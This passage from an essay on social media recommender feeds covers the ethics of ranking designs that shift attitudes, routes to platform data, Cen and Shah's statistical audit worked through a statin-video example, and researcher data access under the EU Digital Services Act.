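Someone could object that all these designs influence what people think, and that researchers have no more right to do this than platforms that use engagement algorithms. Stray and colleagues accept that trying to shift attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions. They respond that they want to make political conflict more constructive, without eliminating it or enforcing agreement.

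Leaving feeds as they are would also influence people, as X's algorithm did. Even a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. Small changes can have unintended effects, as sleep reminders did in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

Transparency makes a feed's influence on users easier to challenge, but a general notice does little to help people recognise that influence. Participants in the shorter trial on X knew that their feeds would change but not in which direction, and about three quarters noticed no effect on their experience. For outsiders to object, a platform would have to publish its ranking rule and the results of its own tests of how the feed affects users.

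Letting users choose what their feed shows makes them partly responsible for how it influences them. But most users keep the default, so whoever sets it still decides for them, and having a choice does little to help people who don't know they are being misled.

A neutral procedure applies the same rule to everyone without deciding who is right. The selection rule for Community Notes comes close to this, since neither side can publish a note alone. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) examined the programme's switch to this rule and found that contributors' behaviour followed ideological lines less afterwards, though negative interactions among them increased. The switch was not randomised, so other changes at the time may have contributed to these results.

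Even this rule is neutral only between groups that disagree. If left and right share a mistaken belief about statins, raters on both sides may reject a note that corrects it. Other procedures involve more judgement than their names suggest. Diverse Approval relied on a language model's guesses about what average Republicans and Democrats would value, and the researchers didn't systematically validate those guesses. Team members set the outrage and conspiracy cut-offs for Challenging Stereotypes by reading sample posts and deciding which were suitable.

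The objection is stronger against rankings that target attitudes than against rankings that supply facts. A person may have good reasons to dislike a political party, and no measurement can settle how warmly they ought to feel about it. Telling a patient on statins how often the drugs cause muscle pain is also an attempt to change his mind, but he can check the figure and would probably want to know it before stopping treatment.

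## Outside audits and access to platform data

To check how a feed changes its users, outsiders need to know what the feed showed each person, what that person came to believe, and what they later regretted, but a platform's logs cover only the first of these.

### Four ways to get the data

| Route | What researchers learn about exposure | What they learn about beliefs and regret | Control over the feed |
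|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration with the platform | Full logs for that platform | Survey answers from users who consent | Can randomise real users' feeds |
| Browser extension | What appears in the user's browser | Survey answers from volunteers | Can reorder, remove or add posts in the browser |
| Automated test accounts | Everything the platform shows the account | Nothing | Can vary how the account behaves |
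| Data donated by users | Whatever the platform's records about the user contain | Survey answers, including about past decisions | None |

Collaboration with platform companies gives the best evidence, as in Meta's 2020 experiments, but it depends on the company's consent. Meta also changed Facebook's ordinary feed while those experiments were running. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, by Stray and colleagues, lists research partnerships between universities and companies among the field's open problems.

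Researchers can use browser extensions without the company's permission, but extensions usually don't record what people see in phone apps, where the patient probably watched his statin videos. Test accounts can show whether finishing one alarming video leads the platform to recommend more of them.

In data donation, users request a copy of their own records from a platform and give it to researchers. EU data protection law entitles users to this copy. Researchers can start with people who may regret a decision and look back at what they watched before making it. For example, they could recruit heart attack patients who had stopped taking a statin, ask what they had believed and what they regret, and compare their viewing histories with those of similar patients who kept taking the drug. Patients would not have to remember which videos they had watched. However, aching legs could have led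 patients both to watch the videos and to stop taking the drug. The records may also omit videos that the feed showed but the user skipped.

### An audit that needs no users

In *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, Cen and Shah (2020) propose an audit that needs no surveys or personal data. The auditor compares the feed a platform selects with a reference feed, which is what the user would have seen based on their own choices, such as whom they follow. The version they presented in 2021 compares the feeds an algorithm produces from any two inputs, such as two users who differ only in their politics. In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) return to the reference feed and suggest using a chronological feed as the reference for Twitter.

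The auditor needs m items from each feed, a way to describe each item in numbers, a statistical model of how those numbers vary, and a false alarm rate ε. The auditor fits the model to each feed, which gives the estimates θ₁ and θ₂, and concludes that the platform has broken the rule if

(θ₁ − θ₂)ᵀ · I · (θ₁ − θ₂) ≥ (2/m) · χ²ᵣ(1 − ε)

I is the Fisher information, which measures how easily someone could learn θ from a feed. The last term is a cut-off from the chi-squared distribution, a standard way to judge whether r estimates differ by more than chance. With a single number per item, a known spread and a 5% false alarm rate, the test becomes

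(difference between the feeds' averages ÷ spread)² ≥ (2/m) · 3.84

Suppose an auditor scores videos from −10 (very reassuring about statins) to 10 (very alarming), with a spread of 2.5. The patient's feed averages 3 and his reference feed averages 1. With 40 videos from each, the left side is 0.64 and the cut-off is 0.19, so the platform fails. With 10 videos from each and the same averages, the cut-off is 0.77, so the platform passes.

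Cen and Shah connect the test to decisions by imagining the "most gullible user", who takes the feed at face value and learns as much from it as the data allow. They model this user as the minimum-variance unbiased estimator, the most precise estimator of θ that is right on average. Someone who only skims headlines, or who stays in favour of vaccines whatever they see, is less affected by the feed. Cen and Shah argue that if the most gullible user would end up with much the same beliefs from both feeds, other users' decisions should be similar too.

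The formal guarantee is narrower. If the two feeds come from the same distribution, the chance of a false alarm is at most ε as the number of items grows large. A pass means only that the auditor found no difference, and a difference is easy to miss in a short feed.

### What the audit can miss

The audit compares the algorithmic feed with a reference, here the patient's chronological feed, and doesn't check whether either is accurate. If he follows several channels that exaggerate side effects, his chronological feed will be alarming too, and an equally alarming algorithmic feed will pass. A platform that replaced those videos with a cardiologist's explanations could fail. Cen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with users who like conspiracy theories, and recommend combining their approach with other rules.

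The algorithm can also change the reference feed. X's algorithm seems to have done this by leading people to follow more conservative accounts. An audit that used their chronological feeds as the reference would count part of the algorithm's influence as the users' own choice. On a service where people mostly watch accounts they don't follow, it isn't clear what the reference should be.

An audit's result also depends heavily on how the auditor describes each item numerically. If the descriptions cover a video's topic and tone but not what viewers would conclude from a series of videos, a feed could replace balanced testimonies with one-sided ones and still pass. Cen and Shah warn that someone could deliberately choose descriptions that make the audit ineffective.

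They also prove that, under certain conditions, a platform can comply without losing engagement or any other reward by making its feed more varied. They see this as an advantage because it encourages platforms to show different viewpoints. But if the spread in the statin example doubled to 5, the left side would fall to 0.16 and the platform would pass, even though the average video would be just as alarming.

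Small differences can also build up. Suppose the patient's feed is more alarming than the reference by only a tenth of the spread. An audit of one day's 40 videos would flag the difference about 7% of the time, barely above the false alarm rate. An audit of all 1,680 videos from six weeks would flag it about 83% of the time if the videos were independent draws, but they aren't, because what he watches today affects what he gets tomorrow.

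Huleihel and Refael (2022), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, therefore model each item as depending on the one before it and add up differences over a set period. They note that a platform facing a one-off test could comply on the day and ignore the rule afterwards. They also average over many users instead of using the most gullible one, partly because a rule built around that user could prevent everyone else from gradually changing their minds. But an average can hide a large effect on a few people, which is why Cen and Shah tested particular pairs of inputs. I think Cen and Shah's argument is stronger for rare, serious harms like the patient's.

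### What EU law requires

The strictest rules in the EU's Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month, or about 45 million people (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The European Commission had designated 28 such services by the end of August 2026, when it added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox (National Law Review, *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

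| Duty | What the platform must do | Use for studying beliefs and regret |
|---|---|---|
| Explain ranking (Article 27) | State the main parameters of its recommender system in its terms and conditions | Shows roughly what the system rewards, but not its effects |
| Offer a feed without profiling (Article 38) | Give users at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling them | Provides a feed for comparison |
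| Assess and reduce systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) | Examine risks from its service, including its recommender system, and act on them | Depends on what the company decides to measure |
| Give vetted researchers data (Article 40) | Provide internal data for research on systemic risks in the EU | Could reveal exposure and results of the company's own experiments |

An audit could use the option without profiling as its reference feed, though if that option is a list of the most popular videos, it might mislead people just as much. The systemic risks include harm to users' physical and mental well-being, so a study of videos that lead people to stop taking their medicine could plausibly qualify for data access. But the law doesn't require companies to measure users' beliefs or regret.

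US law is much less favourable to outside audits. Cen and colleagues explain that Section 230 and the First Amendment limit what lawmakers can require of feeds, while trade secret law helps companies keep their algorithms from researchers.

### How access has worked so far

A delegated act sets the detailed rules for vetted access under the Digital Services Act. The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025) says that the delegated act, published on 2 July 2025, sets procedures and data formats and requires platforms to publish information that helps researchers apply. Researchers apply through an online portal, and national regulators assess the applications. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, tells researchers to check first whether public data would be enough.

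By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, on risks such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features.

Researchers and platforms may also disagree about what counts as data. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that neither the Digital Services Act nor the delegated act defines "data", which lets platforms narrow it to aggregated, anonymised datasets. Such datasets could show how often people in Ireland watched statin videos, but not whether the people who watched most were the ones who came to believe the false claim.

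Enforcement has gone further on public data, which the law covers separately. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. Samuel (2026) reports in *X's Data Access Remedies* that one of the three findings against X was making it too hard for researchers to get public data. Samuel also cites a tracker of applications to X in which no researcher had received direct access.

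In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to fix this. X promised free access, faster screening of applicants and terms that let eligible researchers collect public data automatically. *EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches* (Pala, 2026) reports that the European Board for Digital Services had called the original plan "overall inadequate", and that X has six months to carry out the accepted plan, followed by an external audit. Even if X keeps its promises, researchers can't tell from public posts what appeared in a particular person's feed.

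Meta made binding commitments in November 2026 to simplify how users report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that the European Commission is still investigating how Meta handles disinformation and the visibility of political content. Neither X's data plan nor Meta's commitments require the companies to test whether their recommendations change users' beliefs.

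It is unclear whether any published risk assessment measures belief change or regret. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, write that the reports don't establish whether companies are keeping users safe. Companies had not published all of the 2026 reports by 1 December. Tech Policy Press has a library of the reports, but its search matches exact words, so searching for "regret" would miss a survey that asked whether time was well spent.

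### Privacy, secrecy and gaming

Viewing histories can reveal sensitive information. A patient's history could suggest that he takes a statin, has leg pain and is losing trust in his doctor. The Croatian regulator HAKOM says in *Verified Researchers and Data Access* that researchers get only the access necessary and proportionate for their work. Cen and Shah recommend using hypothetical users, and note that an auditor can work with numerical descriptions of posts and delete them afterwards.

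Hypothetical users can't help researchers study regret, though, because that requires linking real people's histories to their survey answers. Removing every identifier would make this impossible. With participants' consent, researchers could link the two in a secure system and release only group results. This wouldn't fully protect privacy, because a history can include posts by friends who never agreed to take part.

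Companies also object that audits could expose trade secrets. This objection is weaker for audits that measure a feed's effects, because neither Cen and Shah's audit nor a randomised experiment requires the ranking formula. Explaining those effects may require more detail. The Digital Services Act lets platforms ask regulators to amend requests that would expose confidential information or create serious security weaknesses.

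Spammers and propagandists could use a detailed ranking formula to get their posts recommended, so there is good reason to give some information only to vetted researchers. This risk doesn't justify withholding results about beliefs, because knowing that a feed made more people believe a false claim about statins would be of little help to a spammer.

The platform could also game an audit by improving its feed only during the test. Repeated, unannounced tests would make this harder. If the platform supplies both the selected feed and the reference feed, the auditor also needs a way to check that they are genuine, for example by comparing them with data from volunteers who donate their histories or install a browser extension.
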